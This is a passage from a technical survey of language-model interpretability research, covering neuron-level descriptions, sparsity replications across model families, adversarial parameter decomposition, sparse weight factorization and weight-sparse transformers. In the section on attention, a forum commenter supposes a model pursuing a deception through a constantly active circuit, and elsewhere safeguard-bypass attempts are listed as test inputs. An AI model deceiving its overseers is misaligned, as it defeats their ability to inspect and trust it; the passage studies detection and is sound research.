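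They first tested how many activations matter by setting the weakest 92.2% of the experts' neuron activations to zero on every pass through the model. The loss rose by 2.9%. Different neurons are weak on different tokens, so this result does not mean the model could do without 92.2% of those neurons. For example, a neuron that fires only in texts about Colorado would be among the weakest in almost all other texts, but the model may still need it for the ones about Colorado.

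Even a 2.9% rise in loss can reflect a substantial drop in ability. A loss of 2.00 nats would become 2.058, which lowers the typical probability of the right token by about 6%. On the invented training curve used earlier to compare autoencoder scores, a model trained with 48% of the compute would have that loss. The figure for Qwen could be quite different.

Next, to see what neurons do, the team traced which earlier neurons caused a given activation and which later neurons used the result, then grouped similar cases into "modes". Most neurons have a single mode or one that accounts for the overwhelming majority of their effect. One neuron for Colorado, for example, has a rare second mode for tornadoes. Grouping cases this way is a better way to count a neuron's functions than comparing the texts that activate it, because dissimilar texts can trigger the same computation. But the number of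 groups depends on how finely one divides the cases, and Tigges and colleagues say that some neurons really are polysemantic.

Finally, AI agents experimented on neurons and described them in ordinary language. Another model, the judge, received only these descriptions and had to use them.

In the detection test, the judge decided whether a neuron would fire in a passage, and was right 95% of the time when the alternative was random text. Random text makes this fairly easy, because a judge can tell a passage about Colorado from a recipe without determining whether the neuron responds to the state, its mountains or American place names. The same accuracy could also produce mostly false alarms in a search through ordinary text. If a neuron fires in 1% of passages and the judge makes errors at the same rate in both directions, then among 10,000 passages it would correctly flag 95 of the 100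 in which the neuron fires and wrongly flag 495 others. Only 16% of the flagged passages would be correct.

The simulation test is harder. The judge predicted the neuron's activation token by token, and the researchers measured how much of the damage from removing the neuron those predictions could repair:

score = damage repaired by the simulated activations / the most damage that could be repaired

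The result was 73% of the damage that could be repaired, which may be less than the total damage. If removing a neuron did 10 units of damage and at most 8 were repairable, a score of 73% would mean that 5.8 units were repaired, or 58% of the total. The test also covers only passages where the neuron fires strongly. Most importantly, it replaces only one neuron at a time. If simulations replaced thousands of neurons at once, errors would pass from each layer to the next, as they do in replacement models built from transcoders.

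The judge could also write text that made neurons fire more strongly than anything in a collection of 10 billion tokens. A description has to be right about one trigger for this to work, but it can still omit others.

Tigges and colleagues find that stronger activations are more important to the model and easier to describe. They report that most of a neuron's influence comes from activations above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. This partly addresses Heimersheim's earlier concern that the texts which activate a neuron most strongly give a plausible but incomplete picture of it. The concern remains for texts in which many weak activations add up, or in which a usually minor mode becomes decisive.

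The choice of text could matter a great deal. *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* (testingthewaters, 2026) suggests trying the descriptions on made-up patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, system prompts, attempts to bypass a model's safeguards, and the rare tokens that make models behave strangely. People most need explanations in these situations. The post also proposes checking whether an explanation predicts more than a reader could guess from the prompt alone. The activation-reading tools in Karvonen and colleagues' experiments did not meet this standard.

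Description scores also need a baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on transformers with random weights, which have learned nothing. In many settings, the resulting features received automatic scores similar to those from trained models. A high score can therefore reflect structure in the text rather than anything the model has learned. Tigges and colleagues use random directions as a baseline when analyzing what neurons compute.

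### Evidence from other groups

Transluce, a nonprofit AI research lab, had already made a case for neurons in November 2025. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) used gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to an answer. They found that circuits built from neurons can be as small as those built from autoencoder features. About 100 neurons were enough to control whether a model chose a singular or plural verb. On prompts like the one about Dallas and Austin, they found small sets of neurons for individual steps, such as going from a city to its state, and changed the model's answer by manipulating those neurons.

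This method uses the model's own neurons, so it needs no transcoder and avoids a transcoder's reconstruction errors. Li and Subramani found that neuron circuits were inconsistent across examples of the same task. This method can still have that problem, so a small circuit for one prompt may not apply well to another.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), another study from Anthropic, done partly through its fellowship programme, looked at what a neuron contributes to the output as well as what activates it. These can give very different impressions of what the neuron does. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, one neuron makes "John" more likely both in a prompt about the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and in one about the author of the fourth Gospel. The neuron has a single function when judged by its effect on the output,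 but it looks polysemantic when judged by what activates it, and an automated description of when it fires does not mention "John".

The reason is how an MLP computes its output. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026), a companion study of safety uses, describes a neuron as adding its activation times one fixed vector. The context determines the size and sign of the activation, but not the vector's direction. The "John" neuron promotes the name through negative activations, which subtract its vector.

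A fixed vector could still promote two unrelated things together. Shone and Dunlap found this in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, though that isn't the percentage of neurons that do it. Their result doesn't contradict studies that find many unrelated triggers for the same neuron. They also moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that they kept roughly the same meaning across most of the model. If that holds generally, the same description of a neuron's effect works for every later layer that uses the neuron's output.

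Their results on facts are relevant to Heimersheim's argument about having too few neurons. Making the model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but most of those neurons represented concepts related to the fact. By using combinations of neurons, a model could store far more facts than it has neurons, since 1,000 neurons can form 166 million different groups of three. No neuron would need an arbitrary set of meanings. But a complete list of neuron descriptions would still omit most of the facts, because it would not show which combinations the model uses.

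### Neurons per token in larger models

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) tested whether Goodfire's sparsity result, which comes from one model, holds across 23 open models with 270 million to 35 billion weights. Seventeen were dense, meaning every token uses the whole of each MLP, and six were mixture-of-experts models. The study capped the rise in loss at Goodfire's 2.9% and measured how many neurons each model had to keep per token to stay within that limit.

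In Google's Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed for each token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the total number of neurons rose 36-fold, so the number needed rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000. The other dense model families showed the same pattern to different degrees.

| Family | Model sizes (weights) | Neurons needed per token | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
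| Gemma 3 | 270 million to 27 billion | 14,000 to 286,000 | 20.5-fold |
| Qwen3 | 0.6 to 14 billion | 31,000 to 187,000 | 6.1-fold |
| OLMo | 1 to 7 billion | 45,000 to 105,000 | 2.3-fold |
| Granite | 2 to 8 billion | 121,000 to 170,000 | 1.4-fold |

Part of the increase may come from the study setting its limit at 2.9% of the model's loss. Larger models usually have a lower loss, so they have to match their original predictions more closely. The limit is 0.07 nats for a loss of 2.50, compared with 0.10 for a loss of 3.50. This difference seems unlikely to account for a 20-fold increase.

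These numbers are hundreds or thousands of times larger than the 100 or so neurons in Transluce's circuit, but that circuit only has to control the choice between a singular and a plural verb. The neurons in the replication have to preserve the model's probabilities for every possible next token, across all kinds of text. Explaining why a model chose a particular word may take only a few neurons, while a full account of the same prediction could involve hundreds of thousands.

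Even a small share of undescribed neurons is then a large number. If 2% to 4% of the active poles in the largest Gemma model were not understood, as in Cammarata's audit of Qwen3-32B, each token would involve 5,700 to 11,400 poles that are not understood. Many of these might hardly affect the prediction, but nobody could tell which without checking.

The replication also makes Goodfire's result look less extreme. Tigges and colleagues had kept the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in the experts chosen for a token, or 7.8%, but they had also kept every neuron in the shared expert, an MLP that processes every token. Counting those neurons raises the share kept to about 18%. When inneratom-ai ranked all the active neurons together, it had to keep 12% of them to stay within the same limit.

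Mixture-of-experts models may also make neurons look more selective than they are. The router, which chooses the experts for each token, sorts tokens before they reach any expert neuron. In two such models, inneratom-ai measured how selective neurons were on the tokens that the router sent them, and then on groups made by clustering the same tokens with a standard method. The neurons looked almost as selective on the clustered groups, so the sorting accounted for much of their apparent selectivity. Goodfire's model may differ, because its choice of expert depends much less on which token it is processing, and inneratom-ai has not yet tested it.

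None of this tests Cammarata's claim that about 90% of poles have one main job, because a model can use many neurons that are each easy to describe. The replicators plan to test the claim in a separate labelling study, but for now the 90% figure comes only from Goodfire.

### From a described neuron to its weights

*Media Monitor* also reports an estimate from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models. His estimate and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because a person can describe when a neuron fires without understanding the computation that makes it fire.

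A neuron in Llama-3.1-8B has 12,288 weights, 8,192 incoming and 4,096 outgoing, which take up about 197,000 bits at 16 bits each. A 30-word description takes up about 1,400 bits as plain text and leaves nearly all of the weights' values unspecified. Many of those values may not matter, but the description alone doesn't show which. Olah and colleagues met a stronger standard in 2020 when they rebuilt curve detectors by hand from their explanation, whereas detection, simulation and writing new text all leave the neuron's weights unchanged.

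Tracing a neuron's modes brings researchers closer to the weights, because it identifies which earlier neurons drive it in particular contexts, but an explanation of the weights would have to hold in every context. Llama-3.1-8B has 458,752 neurons, which form about 100 billion pairs in which one neuron can write to the residual stream and the other can read from it in a later layer. Describing both neurons in a pair does not show whether the connection between them does anything useful. Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) of Anthropic note in *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* that even perfectly readable units would have to communicate through a stream with too few dimensions to keep them apart. Large weights can therefore connect units that never interact in practice. Their paper, published two months before Cammarata's essay, also treats neurons as polysemantic.

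Even a full explanation of every neuron would leave out part of the model. In Llama-3.1-8B, the MLPs hold 70% of the weights, attention holds 17%, and the embedding and unembedding hold the other 13%. Neurons also depend on attention for much of what they respond to. When the "John" neuron responds to a password-cracking tool mentioned several words earlier, attention heads must have carried that information forward. The percentages from the neuron studies do not account for how the heads select that information.

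## Splitting the weights themselves into parts

Parameter decomposition splits each of the model's own weight matrices into a sum of simple pieces and estimates which pieces the model needs at each position in a text. Because the pieces add up to the original matrices, this approach comes closest to counting explained weights. By contrast, describing a neuron leaves most of its weights' values unexplained, and a transcoder replaces the weights with new ones.

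### Four demands on the parts

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the study of the four-layer model with 67 million weights, sets four demands:

1. The parts sum to the model's weights.
2. As few parts as possible matter for any one input.
3. The parts that don't matter for an input can be removed in any combination, wholly or partly, without changing the output.
4. Each part is simple.

The first demand is needed to ensure that the parts belong to the model being studied, and the fourth to rule out treating the whole model as a single part and counting that as a complete decomposition.

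The parts in this study are parameter subcomponents, pieces of a matrix that each consist of two vectors:

W = Σ<sub>c</sub> u<sub>c</sub>v<sub>c</sub><sup>T</sup> + Δ

Subcomponent c takes the dot product of the incoming vector x with v<sub>c</sub>, multiplies u<sub>c</sub> by the result, and adds that to the output. Each subcomponent of an MLP matrix in this model consists of 3,840 numbers, compared with 2.4 million for the whole matrix. Δ is the difference between the original matrix and the sum of its subcomponents. Splitting an MLP's output matrix by neuron is a decomposition of this kind in which each v<sub>c</sub> picks out one neuron, but here training can choose any direction. A matrix can also have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns, which allows for superposition.

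The third demand matters when parts cancel each other. Suppose that on some text, part A raises the logit of "Paris" by 5 and part B lowers it by 5. Removing both changes nothing, so a test that only removes all the supposedly unneeded parts at once would wrongly count both as unneeded. The stricter test also removes parts separately and partially. Removing only A lowers the logit by 5, and removing half of A lowers it by 2.5, so this test correctly counts both parts as needed on this text.

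The requirement also rules out a decomposition that is only a lookup table. For every text in a collection, one could invent a part that reproduces the model's output on that text alone, then add a final part that makes the sum equal the model's weights. Each text would need exactly one part, but the parts would have no connection to how the model works. This decomposition fails when some of the other texts' parts stay switched on.

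If a decomposition meets the demand, explanations of single texts can be combined. Let S<sub>1</sub> be the parts needed for text x<sub>1</sub> and S<sub>2</sub> those needed for x<sub>2</sub>, and write f(x | S) for the model's output when it uses only the parts in S. Then

f(x<sub>1</sub> | S<sub>1</sub>) ≈ f(x<sub>1</sub> | S<sub>1</sub> ∪ S<sub>2</sub>) and f(x<sub>2</sub> | S<sub>2</sub>) ≈ f(x<sub>2</sub> | S<sub>1</sub> ∪ S<sub>2</sub>)

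In principle, researchers could start from individual texts and build up to an account of the whole model. Explanations based on circuits of attention heads are not guaranteed to add up to such an account.

### From attributions to an adversary

Dan Braun, Lucius Bushnaq and colleagues introduced the approach in early 2025 as attribution-based parameter decomposition. It estimated how much each part contributed to an output and kept a preset number of the highest-scoring parts. Each part was as large as the whole network, so the method was practical only for toy models. The four-layer model uses about 10,000 parts, which would take about 280 billion numbers to store if each were as large as the network.

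Bushnaq, Braun and Lee Sharkey replaced these full-size parts with subcomponents in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (2025). They also trained a function to predict which subcomponents matter on each input, and tested its predictions by removing random amounts of the others. The new method was less sensitive to its settings and better at recovering the known mechanisms of toy models.

In *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models*, Christensen and Smith (2025) adapted the method to transformers. In a toy model trained only to do induction, they found the expected two-step circuit. One subcomponent was enough in each of the query and key matrices, but the second layer's value matrix needed eleven, probably because it has to carry the identity of one token out of 128. They also decomposed GPT-2 small using two sentences, one about Kobe Bryant and basketball and one about Tiger Woods and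 golf. Suppressing one or two directions in the first MLP made the model much less likely to predict the right sport, but it could still name Woods when asked for golf's most famous athlete. The experiment can show where a fact enters the computation, but with only two sentences it gives little evidence about what the same weights do on other text.

Random removal is too weak a test for language models. When thousands of parts are supposedly unneeded, few combinations of them cause harm when removed, so random sampling seldom finds one. Bushnaq and colleagues found that decompositions trained with random removal could do worse than random guessing when an optimizer chose which parts to remove. Their adversarial parameter decomposition, published in May 2026, therefore includes such an optimizer in training.

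### One step of training

Each step of the adversarial method goes roughly as follows.

1. The original model processes a batch of texts, and the program records the activations that enter each of the 24 matrices.
2. A second network reads these activations and assigns every subcomponent at every token position an importance g between 0 and 1.
3. The program multiplies each subcomponent by a strength m = g + (1 − g)r, where r is between 0 and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays fully on. If g is 0, it can have any strength. If g is 0.4 and r is 0.5, its strength is 0.7.
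4. The altered model makes predictions with random values of r, and again with values that an optimizer, the adversary, has adjusted to make the predictions as wrong as possible.
5. Training changes the subcomponents and the second network to lower the total loss.

That loss has five terms:

loss = β<sub>1</sub>D<sub>adversarial</sub> + β<sub>2</sub>D<sub>random</sub> + β<sub>3</sub>Σg<sup>p</sup> + β<sub>4</sub>Σg<sup>p</sup>log<sub>2</sub>(1 + n<sub>c</sub>) + β<sub>5</sub>‖Δ‖²

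The two D terms enforce the third demand by measuring the KL divergence between the original model's predictions and the altered model's. The next term keeps the number of important subcomponents small. Its exponent p falls from 2 to 0.4 during training, which brings the sum closer to a plain count. The last term shrinks the leftover matrix Δ, which the method always treats as unneeded.

The fourth term is there because a single subcomponent can hold two unrelated mechanisms. Here n<sub>c</sub> is the subcomponent's total importance over the batch. A subcomponent that is fully important at 1,000 positions adds a penalty of 1,000 × log<sub>2</sub>(1,001), or about 9,970. Two subcomponents that are each fully important at 500 positions add about 8,970 together, so splitting the mechanisms between them lowers the penalty. Bushnaq and colleagues arrived at this formula largely by trial and error,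 and say they lack a general measure of how simple a part is.

The second network's dimensions imply about 540 million weights, eight times as many as the model has. It also processes the text in both directions, so its estimate of which subcomponents matter at one position can depend on later tokens that the model has not processed yet. The subcomponents can run without this network, but every statement about which ones matter on a text depends on it, and the study does not explain how it produces its estimates.

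### What the decomposition contains

Bushnaq and colleagues allowed 38,912 subcomponents, and training left 9,972 in use. On average, the model needs 205 of these, or 2.1%, at each position. The 9,972 are spread unevenly across the layers, with 3,709 in the first and 848 in the second.

The decomposition covers the 28 million weights in the layers but not the embedding table, so understanding every subcomponent would explain only 42% of the model's weights.

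These counts also give a rough estimate of description length, meaning how many numbers it takes to write the subcomponents down. The second layer uses 386 subcomponents in its attention matrices and 462 in its MLP, which together take about 2.4 million numbers, a third as many as the layer has weights. The total for all four layers is between 15 and 38 million, depending on how many of the subcomponents belong to MLPs, so the full list may be no shorter than the 28 million weights it describes. The description is clearly shorter for a single input, since the 205 subcomponents needed at a typical position take between 1% and 3% as many numbers as the layers have weights.

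The number of subcomponents in use seems to depend more on the model than on the number allowed. Bushnaq and colleagues repeated the decomposition with between half and four times as many subcomponents available, and each time about 6,500 to 7,000 were active at least once per million tokens. With transcoders, by contrast, the number of features in use rises almost in proportion to the number allowed, as broad features split into narrower ones. The strength of the penalties still affects the decomposition. If the frequency penalty is too weak, there are fewer subcomponents, each with more unrelated functions.

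How well the subcomponents reproduce the model depends on which ones are kept active. The table gives this as the share of pretraining compute recovered, a score that Gao and colleagues proposed for autoencoders.

| What stays on | Loss | Compute recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Original weights | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Important ones, with the rest at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
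| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.1 | 2.95 | 11% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 82% measures only how closely the subcomponents sum to the original matrices, because that run leaves out only Δ. It would be just as high for an arbitrary way of splitting the weights. The 8% to 12% figures test the explanation, because they measure how well the model performs with only the parts judged important. A rise in loss from 2.71 to 2.94 lowers the typical probability of the right token from about one in 15 to one in 19.

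Random removal gives a better score because it is milder, leaving an unneeded subcomponent at half strength on average. Bushnaq and colleagues say they could easily have raised the lowest scores by training on them directly. They chose not to because a decomposition can score well on that test for the wrong reasons, much as the lookup table does.

They consider these results better than the 10% for GPT-4, because the subcomponents replace every matrix in the layers, not just the activations at one point. But scores for different models are only loosely comparable.

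### How much removal it survives

The adversary used for evaluation has to choose one set of strengths for all 128 texts in a batch, so it can't tailor them to a single text. It still breaks the model when given more steps to search.

| Steps of adversarial search | KL divergence from the original model |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

Setting all the decomposed matrices to zero gives about 67. So after 320 steps, changing only the parts that the method labels unimportant does more than half as much damage on this scale as zeroing all the matrices. The decomposition therefore does not strictly meet its third requirement.

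Bushnaq and colleagues argue that a decomposition shouldn't have to preserve the model's output under every possible removal of unused parts. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each shift a logit by 0.01, up or down at random. Their effects mostly cancel, leaving a total of about 1. An adversary that removes every part with a downward effect leaves about 5,000 upward ones, which add up to about 50. Ruling out such errors would require researchers to call all 10,000 parts important.

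They suggest asking instead which removals someone would realistically make. A person who wanted to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the parts that matter on biology texts, and that set is very unlikely to match the noise on a text about football. They say they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, though they suspect a better decomposition could be far more robust than this one. Until that is settled, the figure of 205 depends partly on how strong an adversary is used in training, since a stronger one would probably make more parts count as needed.

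The choice makes a large difference on individual prompts. Given "The princess lost", the model predicts "her" with a probability of 0.586. Bushnaq and colleagues first looked for the smallest set of subcomponents that still predicts "her" with all the others turned off. They found six, which gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than in the full model. When an adversary controlled the strength of the others, the probability fell below 0.0005. A search that included the adversary kept 150 subcomponents, but the adversary could still lower the probability to 0.443.

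All six parts contribute to the prediction. Four carry the information that "princess" is female to the next position, and two detect the verb "lost" and promote pronouns. The six outperform the full model because they leave out whatever holds back competing predictions. The indirect-object circuit in GPT-2 small also scored above 100% on some faithfulness tests, and Bushnaq and colleagues think much of the research on such circuits has the same defect.

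Their bracket example shows a more serious problem with ordinary ablation tests. Removing certain attention subcomponents in the second layer from the real model lowers the probability of a closing bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing the same subcomponents from the circuit, with everything outside it turned off, leaves the probability at almost 1, so the usual test would have made them look irrelevant.

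### Parts found and parts understood

Each subcomponent still has to be explained, because the method doesn't identify what it does. An AI system labelled the subcomponents using texts on which they matter. To check whether those texts have something in common, the team used an intruder test, in which a language model is given several texts that activate a subcomponent and one that doesn't, and has to pick out the one that doesn't. When the team ignored importances below 0.1, the subcomponents did about as well as ordinary transcoder features.

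The labels are sometimes wrong or incomplete. One label omits that its subcomponent matters mainly just after the start of a text. Another subcomponent, on the route for "her", responds to female names but also to scientific writing. The team could not interpret one of the subcomponents involved in the bracket prediction. They also traced only the main routes through the 150 subcomponents for "her" and did not try to understand the rest. Replacing "princess" with "prince" gives a circuit of 160 subcomponents, 95 of which are also in the first circuit. The circuits for two almost identical sentences therefore overlap by only 0.44 on the measure that Li and Subramani used.

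The team's graphs show which subcomponents influence each other on one prompt, but not how. They give each connection a single strength and leave out what the MLP's activation function does when several subcomponents feed the same neuron. The graphs also can't be run to compute the model's output. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore describe their explanations as incomplete.

### Attention spread over several heads

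The clearest gain in understanding so far concerns attention. Earlier circuit studies treated each head as a unit, but a subcomponent of a query or key matrix can extend across all six heads in a layer. For head h, the matrix that determines attention becomes a sum over pairs:

W<sup>h</sup><sub>QK</sub> = Σ<sub>c,c′</sub> v<sub>Q,c</sub> (u<sup>h</sup><sub>Q,c</sub> · u<sup>h</sup><sub>K,c′</sub>) v<sub>K,c′</sub><sup>T</sup>

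The product in brackets is a single number that measures how strongly query subcomponent c and key subcomponent c′ interact in that head. In practice it also depends on the distance between the two tokens, because the model uses rotary position embedding. The second layer uses only 15 query and 48 key subcomponents, so 720 pairs account for the attention scores of all six heads.

One pair, made up of a query part and a key part, produces most of the attention to the previous token. The query part matters on 96.7% of tokens and the key part on 99.8%. Their interaction is strongest in the head that researchers would normally label the previous-token head, but it is present in others too. Removing the query part sharply reduced attention to recent tokens in every head that had attended strongly to the previous token, while removing other query parts had no visible effect. The heads seem to copy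 largely different information from the previous token, which may be why the model uses several, though the evidence for this is weak.

The same query part also interacts with a key part that responds to punctuation, brackets and line breaks. This pair makes different heads attend to these boundaries at different distances. In a third example, a query part for verbs like "is" and "seems" interacts with key parts for "it" and "there", mainly in two heads. Together they detect phrases such as "it is" and "there are", though they sometimes connect a verb to an unrelated "it" in an earlier sentence.

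A head is therefore a poor unit for counting explained weights. Even the previous-token head puts only about 60% of its attention on the previous token, and much of the weight that produces this behaviour is in neighbouring heads.

These results also partly answer an objection to the approach. A commenter on *Linkpost Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, the forum post announcing the work, worried that a method that rewards rarely used parts would miss the most important circuits. For example, a model pursuing a deception might use the relevant circuit on a large share of tokens. One of the researchers pointed to the previous-token pair, which the method found even though the model uses it almost constantly. But the researcher conceded that the method would struggle to separate several circuits in one layer if the model used all of them at every position.

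### Editing a single subcomponent

If a subcomponent does one job, changing it should change that job and little else. Bushnaq and colleagues tried to make the model complete every emoticon as a surprised face, with "o" after ":". The edit had to apply only where the model expects an emoticon, so that it wouldn't disrupt other uses of the colon.

They found six subcomponents in the third layer's MLP that respond to the first character of an emoticon and hardly to anything else. They kept the direction v that one of these reads and replaced the direction u that it writes:

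W′ = W − (u + αû<sub>o</sub>)v<sup>T</sup>

Here û<sub>o</sub> is the unembedding direction for "o", scaled to length one, and α sets the strength of the edit. The minus sign is correct because this subcomponent reads a negative number when it detects an emoticon, so the two negatives cancel. The edit made "o" much more likely after the start of an emoticon.

For comparison, the team trained LoRA adapters, small matrices that a standard fine-tuning method adds to existing weights. With 947 training examples, the adapters disturbed other predictions less than the manual edit did. With only ten, they did better than the manual edit within 20 tokens of an emoticon but worse on text in general. The manual edit needed no training examples, which could be useful where labelled data are scarce. The team stresses that it cherry-picked the example, choosing emoticons because the model has subcomponents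 devoted to them.

*Exploration Fine Tuning with Parameter Decomposition*, an account of a hackathon project on the same model, describes fine-tuning only selected subcomponents. Results improved as soon as the author restricted training to one subcomponent labelled as exclusively German. This is a single informal trial, but its result is consistent with that of the emoticon edit.

### Sparse factors and larger models

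*Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (Yan, Huang and colleagues, August 2026) proposes a way to split a matrix with much less computation. The method approximates W as the product AB of two matrices that are mostly zeros. Each column of A and the matching row of B form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs. An adversarial subcomponent may connect to every input and output, but the model needs only a few subcomponents at a time. The sparse units are always on, so the method doesn't need a second network to estimate their importance.

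It also needs less than 1% of the data that transcoders or adversarial decomposition need to replace a matrix equally well. It worked on single matrices in models of up to 27 billion weights. On four standard tasks, its circuits generally had fewer connections than those of the other methods. Counting connections favours a method that limits them by design, but Yan and colleagues also report fewer units.

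The approximation is much rougher when it covers a whole model. Replacing all 48 attention and MLP matrices in GPT-2 small reduced 85 million weights to about 27 million non-zero numbers and gave a loss of 3.90. Fine-tuning those numbers lowered the loss to 3.44. But the fine-tuning trained them to predict text, not to match the original matrices, so the result partly describes a new model.

A factorization can be closer to a matrix's original weights but further from the model's original behaviour. In one experiment, they factorized a matrix once from the weights alone and once using a sample of the model's activations. With three quarters of the numbers set to zero, the first version was closer to the original weights, with a relative error of 0.366 compared with 0.415 for the second. But the second version was closer to the original model's behaviour, because it was accurate in the directions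 that the activations take.

The developers of the adversarial method announced it by calling parameter decomposition "more-or-less ready" for models that people care about. Tests by others do not yet support this. Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, applied the method to one matrix in each of three models and gave an AI judge the intruder test, on which guessing scores 0.20. The method scored 0.37 on GPT-2 small, but only 0.20 on Gemma-2-2B and 0.22 on Qwen-3-8B. Yan and colleagues left the method's original version out of their circuit comparison because its replacement matrix was not accurate enough. Both groups were testing a rival to their own method, and they tested it one matrix at a time, whereas its developers had decomposed all the matrices together. Neither group tried a well-tuned run on a whole large model, which might do better.

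Cao and colleagues' own method scored 0.62 and 0.57 on the two larger models. It trains a matrix's subcomponents together with a sparse autoencoder, so that each subcomponent is active exactly when its matching feature is. Training compares the result with the matrix's output instead of the model's final predictions, which gives a more direct signal in a deep model. In Qwen-3-8B, removing subcomponents to change one chosen feature had an effect 6.7 times as concentrated on that feature as removing random ones, compared with 0.9 times for the adversarial method.

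However, their method drops two of the four requirements, that the subcomponents sum to the weights and that the unneeded ones be removable in any combination, because including them gave mixed or worse results. Without them, the method doesn't rule out the lookup-table kind of solution, and researchers cannot assume that explanations of different texts will combine. The scale is also small, since the Qwen matrix has only about 0.2% of the model's weights.

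The largest model that Cao and colleagues decomposed throughout is GPT-2 small, which they split into 442,368 subcomponents across 72 matrices. Storing these would take about a billion numbers, twelve times as many as the weights they represent. But they show the indirect-object circuit in more detail than whole heads can. In one of the heads that reduce attention to the repeated name, removing a single pair of query and key subcomponents from the weights largely suppressed the head's characteristic attention pattern. The subcomponents that feed this head come from earlier heads for repeated names and for induction, as Wang and colleagues had found. Some subcomponents are still too coarse for the task. One in an induction head responds to the token after any name, while the circuit needs the token after "John".

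## Models trained with few connections

Parameter decomposition looks for simple pieces in an already trained model. Another approach is to train a simpler model from the start. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code while forcing most of their weights to be exactly zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. A weight of zero means no connection, so each neuron has a few dozen connections instead of thousands.

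A member of the team wrote a forum post, *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, which describes zero weights as a very straightforward way to rule out the useless connections that a crowded residual stream creates in ordinary models. The post also says they come at a "terrible cost" in training.

### Training and pruning

Training begins with an ordinary dense model. After every step, the program keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. Over the first half of training, it gradually lowers the share of weights it keeps. It also zeroes about three quarters of the activations at many points in the network.

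Most of the models have eight layers and a residual stream 2,048 numbers wide. With the usual proportions, the layers would have about 400 million weights, and keeping 1 in 1,000 would leave 400,000. The models also have one dense part, a table of how strongly each of the 2,048 possible tokens predicts each possible next token. The table is easy to understand, but it has 4.2 million entries, about ten times as many as those 400,000 weights.

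A circuit in these models consists of nodes and edges. A node is one neuron, one channel (a single number) within an attention head, or a point where a block reads or writes one channel of the residual stream. An edge is one nonzero weight.

Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model has to choose between two ways of continuing some Python code. To find the circuit for a task, they give every node a switch, which applies to all prompts and token positions. Turning a node off freezes it at its average value over the training data. An optimizer then chooses the switches to lower

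task loss + λ × number of nodes left on

where λ sets the price of keeping a node. The target is a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a typical probability of 86% for the right answer.

At any given task loss, the circuits are about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model that predicts code equally well. This comparison counts edges, which favours sparse models somewhat, because nodes in a dense model almost always have far more edges between them. The circuits are sufficient for the tasks, since they still work when every other node is frozen. They also appear necessary, because freezing only a circuit's nodes severely damages the model's performance.

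### Closing a string

A Python string must close with the same type of quote, single or double, that opened it. The model has a circuit for choosing the matching quote.

1. The first MLP reads the embedding of the token that opens the string. One neuron, the quote detector, is positive for both kinds of quote. Another, the quote classifier, is positive for a double quote and negative for a single one.
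2. An attention head in layer 10 uses the detector as its key and the classifier as its value. Its query is practically constant, so it attends to the opening quote whatever the current token is.
3. The head copies the classifier's value to the current position. A positive value makes a closing double quote more likely, and a negative value does the same for a single quote.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges. Its four main components are the two neurons, one query-key channel and one value channel, and they have 41 edges to the rest of the network. The circuit uses 9 of these, or 22%, and the other 32 are unexplained. Some of the circuit's nodes have a single meaning throughout the training data, but others do not, so some of those 32 edges probably serve other purposes. Because there are so few edges to follow, Gao and colleagues are optimistic that researchers could find this circuit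 without any examples of the task.

### Counting brackets

A second task is to decide whether a list should end with one closing bracket or two. The embedding of an opening bracket activates a detector, and a head in layer 2 averages the detector over all the tokens so far:

depth signal = (number of opening brackets) / (number of tokens) × a constant

A head in layer 4 responds only when this signal is above a threshold, and it then promotes two closing brackets.

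Counting brackets by averaging fails on long lists because the average falls as tokens are added. If the constant is 1 and the threshold is 0.07, then after 20 tokens a list with one opening bracket gives 0.05 and a nested list with two gives 0.10, so the model closes both correctly. But if the inner list continues until the sequence reaches token 40, the nested list also gives 0.05, and the model treats it as flat.

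Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit that the model would fail on long lists, and then found this failure in the unpruned model. They also predicted that unmatched opening brackets in an earlier comment would make the model close a flat list twice, and it did. These results are stronger evidence than a pruning score, because the explanation predicted errors on inputs unlike those used to find it. Dense models of similar ability also fail on long lists, which suggests a shared mechanism but does not establish it, since other ways of counting could also get worse with length.

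The edge counts are much less favourable for this circuit. A simplified diagram has 4 edges, but the circuit's six channels have 283. Gao and colleagues also left out 11 attention channels and 48 neurons, which have another 1,217 edges. They thought some of these channels and neurons only amplify signals already present, and rescaled other nodes to compensate. In a third circuit, which tracks whether a variable is a set or a string, the channels have 100 edges. The team doubts that anyone could easily trace these two circuits without examples of the task.

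### Small circuits can be unfaithful

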